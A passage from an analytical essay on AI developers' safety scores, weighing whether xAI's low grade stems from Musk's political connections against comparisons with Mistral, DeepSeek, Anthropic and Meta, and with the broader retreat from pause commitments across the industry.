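DeepSeek and Mistral show that a developer can do badly on safety without Trump's protection. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has the strictest AI law of any government the reviewers considered. Mistral had also signed the Seoul commitments but, like Zhipu AI, had not published the framework it had promised by the time Stelling and colleagues carried out their study. xAI did better than both companies on that promise.

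These cases weaken any argument that attributes xAI's low grade directly to Musk's connections. They don't show that the connections had no effect, since companies can fail for different reasons. Mistral and DeepSeek may also have political support at home. Mistral builds defence systems around the idea of European independence, and American officials accuse DeepSeek of helping the Chinese military.

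Anthropic is a better test, because its relations with the administration were the worst of any large American developer. It replaced its framework in February 2026, the same month Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The new version weakened Anthropic's promise to stop development if it could not make a model safe, and made it depend on what competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from such promises. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had damaged safety frameworks "across the board".

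A company that the president was punishing loosened its policy in the same months as its competitors. Fear of falling behind explains this better than political favour does, and it could also explain why xAI weakened its emergency steps in 2025 and dropped its numerical limits in 2026. xAI had less to loosen, since it had never clearly promised to stop.

Meta's rise supports the same conclusion. Public Citizen lists it among the companies with ties to the administration that they could exploit, yet its score rose in both of the later editions. Meta's ties are weaker than Musk's, and its score improved partly because it answered the questionnaire, but its access to the White House did not force its grade down.

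xAI's low score, its late model card for Grok 4 and its weakened written promises all have parallels at companies without its connections, so they are weaker evidence for the insulation explanation. The comparisons don't account for xAI's extra fall of 0.22 to 0.55 points in the first half of 2026, most of it in governance and openness. That fall came when Musk was back in favour, as the insulation explanation predicts. But in the same months SpaceX bought xAI and the last of Musk's co-founders left, and no other developer in the index went through anything similar. Either event could have left xAI with nobody who had the time or authority to answer outsiders' questions about safety.
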